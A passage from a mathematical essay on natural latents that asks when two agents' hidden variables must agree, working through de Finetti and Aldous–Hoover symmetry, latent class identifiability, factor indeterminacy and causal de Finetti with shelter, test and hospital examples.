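Alice may also care about only a fixed level of precision. If her latent records which tenth of the range contains the bias, it contains log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A batch of 1,000 flips leaves about 0.31 bits of uncertainty about it, and a batch of 100,000 leaves about 0.03. This coarse latent does not mediate, because long batches share much finer information about the bias. But every mediator determines a redundant latent, whether or not that latent mediates. If the two batches of 100,000 are exactly independent given Bob's latent, his latent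 determines Alice's to within about 0.06 bits.

Both errors do vanish if only finitely many biases are possible. In the clinic, the fever rate is either 0.2 or 0.8, and the season mediates exactly between two groups of patients. The remaining uncertainty about the season is 0.065 bits after ten patients, 0.0056 after twenty and less than 0.00001 after fifty. It shrinks exponentially because more data makes the two rates easier to tell apart. A concept that sorts things into a few well-separated kinds therefore fits the theorem better than one that varies continuously.

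### Whether de Finetti's theorem supplies natural latents

In an online discussion of natural latents, a reader noticed that the observables in all the examples seemed to be independent and identically distributed given the latent, and asked for an example where they were not. The reader also wondered whether the large literature on de Finetti-type symmetries might help with the theory, but pointed out that this literature mostly derives conditional independence from symmetry, while the theory of natural latents requires deriving one conditional independence from another.

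The respondent said that natural latents make the observables independent and identically distributed by definition, and that this property achieves little on its own but a good deal when combined with the other condition. The reader objected that the definition seemed to require only independence, since two coins, for instance, could have different biases as long as one bias determined the other. The respondent agreed and withdrew the claim about identical distributions.

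In the derivation for odd and even terms, exchangeability ensures that the de Finetti latent mediates between the two halves, but redundancy comes from the halves being long. A single observation usually gives little information about the latent, however symmetric an agent's beliefs are. De Finetti's theorem therefore yields a natural latent over large groups of samples, but generally not over individual ones.

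Observables also don't need to be identically distributed to share a natural latent. Suppose one coin lands heads with an unknown probability p and a second coin with probability 1 − p. Long batches of flips from the two coins are independent given p, and either batch gives a good estimate of p, so p is as close to a natural latent as it was for a single coin. Yet swapping a flip of the first coin with a flip of the second would change the joint probabilities. The observables can even be different kinds of data, such as a patient's temperature chart and a recording of the same patient's cough. No symmetry connects those two, and an agent looking for a natural latent between them has to find both mediation and redundancy within the data of one patient.

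## Why symmetry between samples says little about features

The guarantees so far concern latents that many rows of a table share, such as the season at a clinic or the bias of a coin. But most everyday concepts apply to one case at a time. "Dog" describes a particular animal and helps explain why that animal's traits go together. In a table with one animal per row and one trait per column, "dog" is a latent within a row, whereas de Finetti's theorem assumes symmetry between rows.

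Exchangeable rows give an agent a latent, the de Finetti latent Q, which assigns a probability to every possible row. But Q is the same for every animal in the table, so it cannot separate the dogs from the cats. De Finetti's theorem does not restrict Q's structure either. Orbanz and Roy (2015) point out in *Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures* that any probability distribution over the possible values of Q is the mixing measure of some exchangeable sequence. The rows can therefore be exchangeable whether the traits under Q are independent, depend on one hidden class or a hundred, or are exact copies of each other.

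*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (October 2024) therefore has to assume that the features are independent given each agent's latents, as well as that the two agents, Alice and Bob, have the same spreadsheet and make the same predictions. The essay's reason for assuming independence is that a model must account for all the interactions between features. Alice's latent is sure to be a function of Bob's only if it is a function of every latent he could use that makes the features independent. Features are always independent given all but one of them, so Bob's latent could be every feature except the first, or every feature except the second, and so on. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable whichever single feature is missing.

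The relationship between rows matters to this argument only for explaining how two agents could come to agree on one distribution, and the rest of the argument concerns the structure within a single row.

A reply in the discussion below the essay contrasts the features that all cats share with the genome of one particular cat. The genome is a good example of a latent within a row, because almost every one of that cat's cells contains a copy of it. But this redundancy comes from biology, and an agent could not have inferred it from judging that the order of the cats is irrelevant.

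### Two traits and many hidden classes

Suppose an animal shelter records whether each animal comes when called and whether it plays fetch. After thousands of rows, Alice and Bob agree on these probabilities for the next animal:

| | Plays fetch | Does not play fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Comes when called | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Does not come | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The two traits agree with probability 0.8. Alice explains this with a hidden class. In her model, half the animals are dogs and half are cats. A dog has each trait with probability a, a cat has each with probability 1 − a, and the traits are independent given the class. They then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which equals 0.8 if a = (1 + √0.6)/2, or about 0.887.

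Bob has no concept of a dog. His latent is the first trait, whether the animal comes when called. Given that trait, whether the animal plays fetch matches it with probability 0.8. Any two observables are independent given one of them, so the two traits are trivially independent given Bob's latent.

Both latents mediate between the observables, and both models give the four probabilities in the table, but neither latent determines the other. Bob's latent is one of the observables, so Alice's model specifies how it relates to her latent. Under her model, knowing either latent leaves 0.51 bits of uncertainty about the other.

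Observing more animals would not help. Both agents would learn more precisely how often the traits agree, but each animal has its own class and only two traits that bear on it. Under Alice's model, an animal's two traits would leave an average of 0.29 bits of uncertainty about whether it is a dog, even after she had observed a million other animals.

The natural latent theorem cannot reconcile Alice and Bob, because this pair of traits has no exact natural latent. All four combinations of answers have positive probability, so only a constant could be redundant, and a constant cannot mediate between correlated traits. The approximate theorem doesn't help either, because each trait leaves 0.51 bits of uncertainty about Alice's class, so its bound for another mediator is 1.02 bits, more than the 1 bit the class contains.

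Alice's and Bob's latents are also just two of a continuous range. Suppose a hidden class splits the animals evenly, the first trait matches it with probability a₁, and the second matches it with probability a₂. The class reproduces the table whenever

(2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1) = 0.6.

The data determine only the product of a₁ and a₂, so agents can differ in the individual values. Alice has a₁ = a₂ = 0.887, Bob has a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.8, and another agent could have a₁ = 0.95 and a₂ = 0.833.

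Alice's latent is more economical than Bob's. It contains 0.71 bits of information about the two traits, the least that any mediator can contain (Wyner's common information for the pair), while Bob's contains 1 bit. This could be a reason to call hers the natural way to divide the animals, but expecting agents to choose it requires the extra assumption that they prefer economical latents, which exchangeability of the rows does not imply.

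We could also exclude Bob's latent by requiring a latent to give both traits the same conditional probabilities. The traits are exchangeable, since swapping the table's two columns of data leaves the probabilities the same. *Some Remarks on Hidden Variables and the ERP Paradox* applies a theorem by the philosopher Patrick Suppes and his colleague Mario Zanotti to such cases. If two yes-or-no variables are exchangeable, a latent that makes them independent and gives both the same conditional probabilities exists exactly when their correlation is not negative. Here the correlation is 0.6, so such a latent exists, and Alice's is an example.

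However, it is not the only one. A third agent, Dan, might think that 30% of animals are eager and have both traits, 30% are aloof and have neither, and 40% are moody, with a separate fair coin toss deciding each trait. An animal then has both traits with probability 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4, as in the table. Dan's classes treat the traits alike and mediate between them, but there are three, and none corresponds to "dog". In general, each class has a single rate at which its members show each trait, and any set of classes reproduces the table if these rates have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.15. Two features are too few to choose between such sets, though three or more are sometimes enough.

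### Why some latent always makes features independent

Scientists often treat conditional independence as a sign that they have found a real cause. If fever and headache tend to occur together, doctors look for a disease that accounts for both. Suppes and Zanotti (1981) call this the common cause criterion. In *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, they show that for any finite number of two-valued variables, a latent variable satisfying the criterion exists if and only if the variables have a joint distribution.

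This condition can fail. Suppose three yes-or-no variables are each evenly split, and each pair agrees only a quarter of the time. At least two of any three yes-or-no answers must match, so the three rates of agreement must add up to at least 1. Here they add up to 0.75, so no joint distribution could produce them. This also happens in quantum mechanics, where some sets of measurements have no joint distribution. In a data table, though, every row contains a value for every column, so the joint distribution always exists, as does a latent that makes the features independent.

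This is no great achievement, because the proof builds the latent from the features themselves. With n yes-or-no features, a row can take 2ⁿ forms. Suppes and Zanotti give each form its own number and let the latent be that number. Anyone who knows the latent then knows every feature of the row, and known quantities are trivially independent. For twenty traits, the latent would have 1,048,576 values, one for each possible combination. Suppes and Zanotti add that the "artificial character" of this latent severely limits its scientific interest.

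Feature-level independence alone therefore rules out very little. The spreadsheet argument relies on this, because the latents it assigns to Bob are nearly as artificial as the one in the proof. Since so many latents qualify, a latent that each of them determines has to meet strict conditions.

Suppes and Zanotti end with a less artificial case. Two normally distributed quantities with a positive correlation ρ are independent given a normally distributed latent whose correlation with each of them is √ρ. If people's heights and weights had a correlation of 0.6, a latent "size" with a correlation of about 0.77 with each would explain that correlation. By their formula for partial correlation, a latent with correlations of 0.95 and 0.63 would also work, because the product is also about 0.6. Such a latent looks more like a scientific concept than a list of all possible rows does, but the data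 still don't determine it.

### What further symmetry adds

An agent may see more symmetry in a table than the irrelevance of the order of its rows. Let Xᵢⱼ be the entry in row i and column j of a table that is infinite in whichever directions one may reorder it. Let α, βᵢ, ηⱼ and λᵢⱼ be independent random numbers, all uniform between 0 and 1. There is one α for the table, one βᵢ for each row, one ηⱼ for each column and one λᵢⱼ for each cell. Different symmetries then correspond to different formulas:

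| What one may reorder without changing the joint probability | Formula for Xᵢⱼ |
|---|---|
| Whole rows | fⱼ(α, βᵢ) |
| The entries of each column, separately from the other columns | fⱼ(α, λᵢⱼ) |
| Whole rows and whole columns | f(α, βᵢ, ηⱼ, λᵢⱼ) |
| Whole rows, and the entries of each row separately from the other rows | f(α, βᵢ, λᵢⱼ) |

In each case, some function f (or some list of functions fⱼ, one per column) generates the joint distribution that the agent assigns to the table.

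The formula for whole rows is de Finetti's theorem in a form that Aldous (2009), in *More uses of exchangeability*, calls the construction viewpoint. The number α determines Q, and βᵢ then determines which row is drawn from Q. βᵢ is a latent for its row only in Suppes and Zanotti's artificial sense, because together with α it determines the entire row.

If the distribution stays the same when each column is reordered separately, then Q is a product of one distribution per column, as Fortini and Petrone observe, so the features are independent given the sample-level latent alone. But this symmetry holds only if it doesn't matter which entries share a row. Shuffling only the shelter's fetch column would make the traits agree half the time instead of 80% of the time. So an agent with this symmetry needs no latent within the row, because it sees no dependence there left to explain.

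### When rows and columns are both exchangeable

The Aldous–Hoover theorem, which David Aldous and Douglas Hoover proved independently around 1980, gives the formula for whole rows and whole columns. Orbanz and Roy recommend this symmetry for tables whose rows and columns stand for two sets of entities, such as a film website's users and the films they rate. In this example, α is whatever affects all the ratings, βᵢ describes user i, ηⱼ describes film j, and λᵢⱼ is the chance element in user i's opinion of film j. Given α, all the βᵢ and all the ηⱼ, the ratings are independent.

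The *row latent* βᵢ is the same kind of latent as "dog". It belongs to a single row and affects every feature in it. A proof in Austin (2013), *Exchangeable random measures*, shows how symmetry between columns produces it. Applying de Finetti's theorem to the rows gives a random distribution Q over whole rows. Reordering the columns does not change the agent's beliefs about the table, and the mixing measure is unique, so reordering the columns cannot change the agent's beliefs about Q either. Austin proves that a random distribution with this symmetry is a mixture of products. One can therefore draw a row from Q by first drawing a number t and then drawing each entry independently from a distribution that depends on t and on the column. This t, drawn anew for every row, is the row latent. Applying de Finetti's theorem again, this time to the columns, separates α from the ηⱼ.

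Pęski (2008), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Invariant Distributions*, explains which of these variables an agent can learn. A user's tastes and a film's quality each affect infinitely many cells, so an agent can learn them from enough ratings. The chance element λᵢⱼ affects only one cell, so no other rating is informative about it.

This closes the gap between samples and features. Suppose an agent has seen enough rows to know α and the column variables, and a new user's ratings are split into odd-numbered and even-numbered columns. The two sets are independent given the row latent. Each set is infinite, so by the law of large numbers it also determines everything about the row latent that affects ratings. That part of the row latent is therefore an exact natural latent over the two halves of the row, and Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies. The shelter's two traits were also interchangeable,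 but two entries are too few to determine a row's latent in this way.

The agent cannot fully determine the function f from the distribution of the table. Aldous calls the uniqueness of f "surprisingly subtle". Austin states the standard result that if two functions give the table the same distribution, changes of variables that preserve the uniform distribution turn both into the same function. Pęski (2011), in *Prior symmetry, similarity-based reasoning, and endogenous categorization*, has an example that shows what this means for the latents. There are two types of customer and two types of film, action and romance. Customers of one type like exactly the action films, and customers of the other type like exactly the romances. Swapping the two customer labels and also the two film labels would leave every rating the same. The ratings therefore determine which customers are of the same type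 but not which type is which. If Alice and Bob choose their labels separately, the labels will match for all the customers or for none of them, so they can translate all the labels by comparing a single customer.

Symmetry also does not guarantee that the row latent affects the entries. In another of Pęski's examples, every film is either good or bad, and everyone likes the good ones. The table has exchangeable rows and columns, but knowing who the customer is makes no difference to any prediction.

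### Why columns are seldom exchangeable

For most tables, the symmetry between columns is not believable. If height in centimetres and weight in kilograms were exchangeable, an agent would have to consider a person of 170 centimetres and 70 kilograms exactly as likely as one of 70 centimetres and 170 kilograms. Converting both columns to standard units removes this absurdity, but exchangeability would still require the agent to expect the same relation between every pair of columns. Anyone who knows what the columns mean expects height to be more closely related to shoe size than to the last digit of a phone number.

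Pęski gives a more extreme case. The rows are people, the columns are ages, and an entry is 1 if the person is alive at that age. Anyone alive at 60 was also alive at 59, so the order of the columns carries a lot of information.

The symmetry is more plausible for an agent that doesn't know what the columns represent. For a public competition, Netflix released about 100 million ratings that 480,000 customers gave to nearly 18,000 films, identifying each customer and film by number. By Pęski's reasoning, someone who used only these numbers would have no reason to treat any two films differently before looking at the ratings, but someone who also read the titles would. So of two agents who see the same ratings, only the one without the titles has the symmetry that supplies the row latent.

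Pęski's main results still hold if an agent uses prior knowledge to sort the columns into finitely many groups, such as books and films, and considers the columns within each group interchangeable. But the groups must be large. In a medical record with one column each for height, weight, age and blood pressure, each group would contain only one column, so there would be nothing to reorder within it.

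The Aldous–Hoover theorem, like de Finetti's, needs an infinite table. *Sharp Total Variation Bounds for Finitely Exchangeable Arrays* (2014) explicitly bounds the error for a finite table that is part of a larger one with the same symmetry. This justifies using the theorem when a few rows and columns come from many interchangeable ones, but the shelter's two traits are not a small sample from a long list of similar traits.

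### When each row is its own sequence

A table can also have a row latent without any symmetry between whole columns, if each row is a series of repeated trials. In *An Aldous-Hoover type representation for row exchangeable arrays*, Donald and Swanson (2025) imagine a souvenir machine that mangles every penny it presses. Each penny has its own bias, and the machine may tend to produce pennies that favour heads. Row i contains the tosses of penny i. Neither the order of the pennies nor the order of any one penny's tosses matters.

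Donald and Swanson call such a table *row exchangeable*. The name can mislead, because their condition is stronger than exchangeability of the rows. It is even stronger than the condition of the Aldous–Hoover theorem, because it allows the tosses of one penny to be reordered while the others stay in place.

The extra symmetry removes the column variable ηⱼ from the formula. To prove this, Donald and Swanson start from the Aldous–Hoover formula and move each penny's tosses to a separate set of columns, which leaves all the probabilities unchanged. No two pennies now share a column, so each column variable affects only one toss, and one can count it as part of that toss's own chance element.

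The result is de Finetti's theorem at two levels. Each row has its own distribution, and its entries are independent draws from it. The rows' distributions are themselves independent draws from a distribution over distributions, which describes the machine. The distributions at both levels are unique with probability one, unlike the function f in the Aldous–Hoover theorem. Any two agents with the same predictions therefore assign the same probabilities to the possible values of the penny's bias, and an infinite row of tosses determines the actual value. The bias is an exact natural latent over two halves of the row, for the same reason as in the single-coin case.

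Statisticians use this symmetry to model text. Fortini and Petrone describe one such model, the *hierarchical Dirichlet process*, in which a document is a sequence of words whose order does not matter, and each document has its own mixture of topics. Ignoring word order allows the model to have a latent variable for each document, but it discards all the information that word order conveys.

In the shelter, the columns would have to record whether an animal comes when called on Monday, on Tuesday and so on. Each animal would then have a latent rate of obedience, and two agents would agree on it. But the concept "dog" is supposed to connect different traits, such as obedience, barking and ear shape, and an agent cannot treat these as repeated trials of one thing.

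### Categories from symmetry over objects and properties

Pęski's 2011 paper uses the symmetry of rows and columns to explain why people sort things into categories. The rows are objects, the columns are properties, and each entry records whether the object has the property. An agent sees one entry at a time and tries to predict each before seeing it. At first, it considers all the objects interchangeable and all the properties interchangeable, and it makes no explicit assumptions about similarity or categories.

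A preference for similar objects still follows. Suppose we compare a falcon and a chicken, writing 1 for each property on which they match and 0 for each on which they differ. Because the properties are interchangeable, this sequence is exchangeable, so by de Finetti's theorem the agent treats it as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The more matches the agent has seen, the more it expects the birds to match on the next property. If it starts with a uniform distribution over the rate of matches, it assigns the next match a probability of 0.75 after eight matches in ten, and 0.33 after three in ten.

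Pęski then constructs a learning method that uses explicit categories. It assigns every object to one of k categories and every property to one of k others, and predicts each entry from its pair of categories alone. It starts with equal probability on all assignments and updates by Bayes' rule. As data accumulate, it comes to favour assignments with nearly the lowest entropy, meaning those that make the entries within each pair of categories most predictable. A more flexible version also learns how many categories to use.

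The main theorem compares this method with an ideal agent that knows the true symmetric distribution behind the table. If the number of observed entries grows faster than the number of different objects and properties in them, the method's predictions approach the ideal agent's on average over time, whichever symmetric distribution is true. Any other strategy that does equally well in all symmetric environments must eventually make nearly the same decisions. Pęski concludes that categorizing is an optimal way to make predictions, not a shortcut people take because they cannot do better.

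Some evidence about human reasoning fits the model. In experiments by Daniel Osherson and colleagues in 1990, people read that robins and bluejays use serotonin as a neurotransmitter. Of the 80 participants, 59 thought this was a better argument that sparrows use it than that geese use it. People also found varied evidence more convincing. When 80 participants judged whether all mammals shared a property, 76 thought that hippopotamuses and hamsters having it was a stronger argument than hippopotamuses and rhinoceroses having it. Pęski derives a version of this effect from symmetry as well.

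When participants had to choose, 40 out of 60 thought that a fact about mice was better evidence for the same fact about bats than the other way around. If a person initially considers the fact equally likely for both animals, the laws of probability make the two arguments equally strong, so no Bayesian model of this kind can explain the preference either.

The experiments also show how unusual the symmetry is. The psychologists chose properties that the participants knew almost nothing about, to give them no reason to distinguish one property from another. Outside the laboratory, people know that an animal's teeth are a better guide to its diet than the colour of its coat.

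The theorem's most important limit for agreement between agents is that it concerns predictions. It shows that the best strategies all behave as if they used categories, but not that they use the same ones. Suppose the true row latent is continuous, such as an animal's size. The method can approximate it by dividing the range of sizes into many intervals, and the predictions will be nearly the same wherever the boundaries lie. Alice and Bob could each sort the animals into a hundred size categories and predict equally well even if none of their boundaries matched.

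## Conditions that fix a latent within each sample

At the animal shelter, two traits were too few to single out Alice's hidden class. Suppose the shelter also records whether each animal barks at strangers. After thousands of rows, Alice and Bob agree that the next animal has all three traits with probability 0.35, none of them with probability 0.35, and each of the six mixed combinations with probability 0.05. Any two of the traits have the same joint probabilities as before.

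Bob's old latent, whether the animal comes when called, no longer makes the other two traits independent. Among the animals that come, 80% play fetch and 80% bark, so independence would require 64% to do both, but 70% do. Alice's latent, whether the animal is a dog or a cat, still works. If dogs have each of the three traits independently with probability 0.887, and cats with probability 0.113, the model reproduces the probabilities of all eight trait combinations.

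### Three traits and two classes

A model with a two-valued class and three yes-or-no traits has seven free parameters: the proportion of animals in the first class, and a rate for each trait in each class. The table of probabilities has eight entries that add up to 1, so it also has seven free numbers. With two traits, the model has five parameters but the table has only three free numbers, so a continuous range of models fits the same table.

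For three traits, one can solve for the parameters directly. Let π be the proportion of animals in the first class, and let dᵢ be the rate of trait i in the first class minus its rate in the second. Let cᵢⱼ be the covariance of traits i and j, and let t be the average product of the three traits' deviations from their means. If the traits are independent within each class, then

cᵢⱼ = π(1 − π)dᵢdⱼ and t = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)d₁d₂d₃.

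Dividing t² by the product of the three covariances removes the unknown differences:

t² / (c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2π)² / (π(1 − π)).

The left side comes from the table. If π solves the equation, so does 1 − π, and the two solutions differ only in which class comes first. The covariances then give the differences dᵢ, and each trait's overall frequency gives its two rates. In the shelter, t is zero, so the classes are equally common. Each covariance is 0.15, so dᵢ² is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6, which gives Alice's rates of 0.887 and 0.113.

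The formulas also show that some tables have no such model. The product of the three covariances can never be negative in such a model, so a two-valued class cannot explain three traits if every pair is negatively correlated.

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, build on a general theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal. It covers three features and r classes, where each feature may have any number of values. For each feature, write a matrix with one row per class, listing the probabilities of the feature's values in that class. The *Kruskal rank* of the matrix is the largest number I such that any I of its rows are linearly independent. If the three ranks satisfy

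I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

and every class has a positive proportion, the joint distribution of the features determines all the parameters, up to the names of the classes. In the shelter, r is 2, and a trait's rank is 2 if its rate differs between the classes and 1 if it does not. The sum must be at least 6, so the theorem applies when all three traits depend on the class.

By this result, two agents who both use a two-valued class and make the same predictions must have models that are equal in law, apart from the labels. The class of a particular animal can still be uncertain. In Alice's model, an animal with all three traits is a dog with probability 0.998, but an animal with two of the three is a dog with probability only 0.887. On average, the three traits leave 0.17 bits of uncertainty about the class. If Alice and Bob both used this model and independently drew each animal's class at random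 given its traits, they would disagree about roughly 6% of the animals.

### Counting classes and features

Kruskal's theorem compares only models with the same number of classes. Dan sorted the animals into three classes, eager, aloof and moody. In his model, the probability that an animal has all three traits is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.35, and the probability of each mixed combination is 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05. His predictions are therefore identical to Alice's, so the third trait does not settle their disagreement. A fourth trait of the same kind would settle it, because the probability that an animal has all four traits would be 0.31 in Alice's model and 0.325 in Dan's.

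For larger numbers of classes, Allman, Matias and Rhodes combine the features into three groups and treat each group as a single feature with many values. They find that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no features are enough for r classes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Two classes need three features, and four classes need at most five. A thousand classes need at most 21 and, by a count of parameters, at least 14.

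The bound holds for *generic* parameters, so the exceptions have probability zero if one picks the parameters at random from a continuous distribution. The exceptions include models in which two classes have exactly the same rates for every feature, since one could then move animals between those classes without changing any prediction. Statisticians have used latent class models for decades, for example to identify bacteria, although they knew that the parameters were not always identifiable. Allman and colleagues explain this apparent contradiction by showing how rare the exceptions are.

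The data may not determine a model's parameters even when the table has more free numbers than the model has parameters. With three classes and four yes-or-no features, the model has 14 parameters and the table has 15 free numbers. But the statistician Leo Goodman found that the distributions this model can produce form a space of only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many choices of parameters generally give the same predictions. Dan would therefore need a fifth trait before the data determined his three-class model.

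More features also reduce the uncertainty about each animal. Nine traits like the shelter's would leave 0.008 bits of uncertainty about Alice's class. With 18 such traits, one could split each row into two sets of nine. The sets would be independent given the class, and each would nearly determine it, so the natural latent theorem would apply. Any latent that made the two sets independent would leave at most 0.016 bits of uncertainty about Alice's class, even if the latent had a different number of values than the class.

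### Rival factors in long tests

Alice's class becomes clear after a few traits because it has only two well-separated values. A continuous latent, such as Spearman's general intelligence, is harder to determine, though three features can again determine the model. If a single factor accounts for the correlations r₁₂, r₁₃ and r₂₃ between three test scores, the first test's squared correlation with the factor is r₁₂r₁₃/r₂₃. For example, if every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.25, each test has a correlation of 0.5 with the factor.

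But different factors can still fit those parameters, and two of them can have a correlation as low as 2ρ² − 1, the minimum given earlier, which the psychometrician Louis Guttman derived. Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the factor and its best prediction from the tests, and it equals p/(p + 3) for p tests like these. If two agents each construct the factor by adding an independent random remainder to its best prediction, the correlation between their versions is ρ². The correlation falls to the minimum when one agent adds the remainder that the other subtracts.

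| Number of tests | Correlation if the remainders are independent | Lowest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.994 |

Peeters describes this geometrically by drawing variables as arrows, with the cosine of the angle between two arrows equal to the correlation between the variables. All the rival factors then lie on a cone around the best prediction. With three tests, each rival is at 45 degrees to the prediction, so two rivals on opposite sides of the cone are at right angles and therefore uncorrelated. As the number of tests grows, the cone narrows and the rivals converge.

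H. T. H. Piaggio showed in the 1930s that the arbitrary part of Spearman's factor vanishes as the number of tests goes to infinity. Peeters extends this to models with any fixed number of factors, including correlated ones, and shows that some arbitrariness remains with any finite number of features. The result doesn't require normally distributed scores. Peeters concludes that the model may be a poor fit for traditional psychological surveys but a good one for data with a very large number of features.

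The added features must carry enough information. Peeters assumes that each factor affects a fixed share of the features and that its effects do not shrink towards zero. If a test's signal is its variance due to the factor divided by the rest of its variance, and s is the sum of the signals, then ρ² = s/(1 + s). If the tests have signals of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, s never exceeds 1, so ρ² never exceeds 0.5. Two psychologists could give infinitely many such tests and still arrive at uncorrelated factors.

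The agents must also add the same features. Suppose Alice and Bob begin with the three tests above and choose uncorrelated rival factors. Alice then adds a thousand tests that depend on her factor, and Bob adds a thousand that depend on his. Each agent's extended battery fits a one-factor model and almost determines that agent's factor, but the two factors remain uncorrelated. In the limit of many features, the factor model therefore gives equivalent factors only to agents who share the whole table.

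### An unlimited supply of questions

Factor analysis assumes that a latent exists and that the scores depend on it linearly. Ellis and Junker (1997), in *A characterization of monotone unidimensional latent variable models*, begin with the observations instead, as de Finetti did. They consider one person's answers to an endless series of test questions and ask when a single ability can explain them. Given that ability, the answers must be independent of each other, and a person with more of it must do at least as well on every question.

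They prove that such an ability exists and can be recovered from the answers if and only if the agent's probabilities for the answers satisfy two conditions. The first, *conditional association*, applies to any two scores on a set of questions that never fall when an answer changes from wrong to right. Among people with the same result on other questions, however that result is summarised, the two scores must not have a negative covariance. The second, *vanishing conditional dependence*, requires any two separate sets of answers to become independent as one conditions on more and more of the remaining answers. Yuan and Clarke define both conditions in *Manifest Characterization and Testing for Certain Latent Properties*.

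An exam that mixes mathematics and reading will usually fail the first condition. Among people with the same total score on a long list of other questions, those who are better at mathematics tend to be worse at reading, since otherwise their totals would differ. Within this group, a right answer to a new mathematics question therefore makes a right answer to a new reading question less likely, which no single ability can explain.

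Two questions about the same passage can break the second condition. If a person misunderstands the passage, both answers are likely to be wrong, and no number of answers about other passages will reveal the misunderstanding. The two answers therefore always remain dependent. Accounting for this would require a latent for that passage, but two answers are too few to determine it.

A companion paper, *Tail-Measurability in Monotone Latent Variable Models* (Ellis and Junker, 1997), explains in what sense the answers determine the ability. A latent is *tail-measurable* if one can still estimate it with ever-increasing accuracy after deleting any finite set of questions. De Finetti's latent is also tail-measurable.

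A long enough block of questions determines the ability to within a small error. The remaining questions still determine it, so one can pick a second block with a smaller error, then a third, and so on. The odd-numbered blocks together determine the ability exactly, and so do the even-numbered blocks. These two sets are independent given the ability, so the ability is an exact natural latent over them. If Alice and Bob each have an ability that meets the conditions, they can choose blocks long enough for both, so their abilities must be equivalent.

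Alice and Bob may still use different scales. Alice could measure ability from 0 to 100, and Bob by the percentage of people who have less of it. Ellis and Junker describe their latent as unique in an ordinal sense, so Alice and Bob will agree on who has more ability even if their numbers differ.

The theorem resembles de Finetti's, but it applies along a row instead of down a column, and the entries need not be interchangeable. One question may be easy and the next very hard, and the answers can be real numbers, such as the time taken on each question. Exchangeable sequences of yes-or-no answers satisfy both conditions, but so do many sequences in which order matters. Ellis and Junker replace de Finetti's judgement of symmetry with judgements that observations are positively associated and redundant. By contrast, the Aldous–Hoover theorem gives each row a latent only if the columns are interchangeable.

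Both conditions concern only observable quantities, so data can count against them. Yuan and Clarke propose a statistical test for vanishing conditional dependence, though they say it needs extensive development before anyone can use it. Even a good test could not fully confirm the condition, because it describes a limit as the number of questions grows to infinity, and real exams have a finite number.

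### Records from several hospitals

We can learn more from a table with only two columns if its rows come from several places. Suppose the table records whether each patient at many hospitals has a fever (X) and whether a doctor diagnoses them with flu (Y). Each hospital has its own fever rate, θ, and its own rates of flu diagnosis, ψ, for patients with and without a fever.

Within one hospital, the order of the patients is irrelevant, so de Finetti's theorem supplies a latent for the hospital. But it supplies only a distribution over the four combinations of fever and diagnosis, and does not divide this distribution into parts. Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2023), in *Causal de Finetti*, add a condition that does. Given the first n patients' fevers, the next patient's fever must carry no information about the first n patients' diagnoses, for every n:

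(Y₁, …, Yₙ) is independent of Xₙ₊₁ given (X₁, …, Xₙ).

They prove that an infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no pairs satisfies this condition if and only if

P(x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ) = ∫∫ ∏ᵢ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, ψ) P(xᵢ | θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ).

The product runs over the n patients. The two latents have separate mixing measures, μ and ν, so they are independent. One governs the cause, and the other governs the mechanism by which the cause produces its effect.

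For example, let θ be 0.2 or 0.8, and let a hospital's doctors diagnose flu in either 50% or 90% of patients with a fever, with all four combinations equally likely. They diagnose flu in 10% of patients without a fever. Now pick two patients from the same hospital:

| Prediction about the first patient | Second patient | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Flu diagnosis, given a fever | has a fever | 0.70 |
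| Flu diagnosis, given a fever | has no fever | 0.70 |
| Fever, given a flu diagnosis | has a flu diagnosis | 0.93 |
| Fever, given a flu diagnosis | has no flu diagnosis | 0.82 |

The second patient's fever is evidence about the hospital's fever rate, but that rate doesn't affect how its doctors diagnose a patient already known to have a fever. The second patient's diagnosis is also evidence about the fever rate, which does affect how likely a diagnosed patient is to have a fever. This asymmetry shows that fever influences diagnosis and not the reverse.

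Records from a single hospital could not show this. The hospital's rates are fixed, so its patients are independent of each other, and data on the second patient would not improve either prediction. Guo, Tóth and colleagues prove more generally that exchangeable data can determine a unique causal graph if the data have exactly the independences the graph implies. They extend their representation theorem to any number of variables, each with finitely many values and a separate latent for its mechanism.

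*Causal de Finetti Theorems*, a set of informal research notes, contains a version of the result as a conjecture. The conjecture assumes only that one patient's diagnosis is independent of one other patient's fever, given the first patient's fever. This constrains only a few averages of θ and ψ, so it does not guarantee that the two latents are independent. The published theorem avoids this problem by assuming the condition for groups of every size.

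Guo and colleagues tested an algorithm based on these ideas on simulated data. In the first experiment, they generated two variables in many environments, with two samples from each. Either variable could cause the other, or the two could be unrelated, and the relation was sometimes nonlinear. Over 100 repetitions, the algorithm was right more often than six existing methods, and its accuracy approached 100% as the number of environments grew. In the second experiment, it recovered graphs of three yes-or-no variables more accurately than those methods.

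The simulations satisfied the assumption that causes and mechanisms vary independently, so they provide no evidence of how often it holds in reality. A doctor who knows that flu is going around may diagnose it more readily, and then θ and ψ are no longer independent. The first experiment also used continuous variables. The representation theorem covers only variables with finitely many values, though Guo and colleagues expect it to extend to continuous ones.

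This theorem concerns latents that many rows share. A hospital's fever rate and diagnosis rates are long-run frequencies, so two agents who watch the same hospital indefinitely will agree on them. The theorem therefore establishes equivalence for these latents, and it also gives a reason to divide the de Finetti latent one way rather than another. But it does not introduce a hidden quantity for an individual patient, such as an infection.

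### From hospitals to hidden sources

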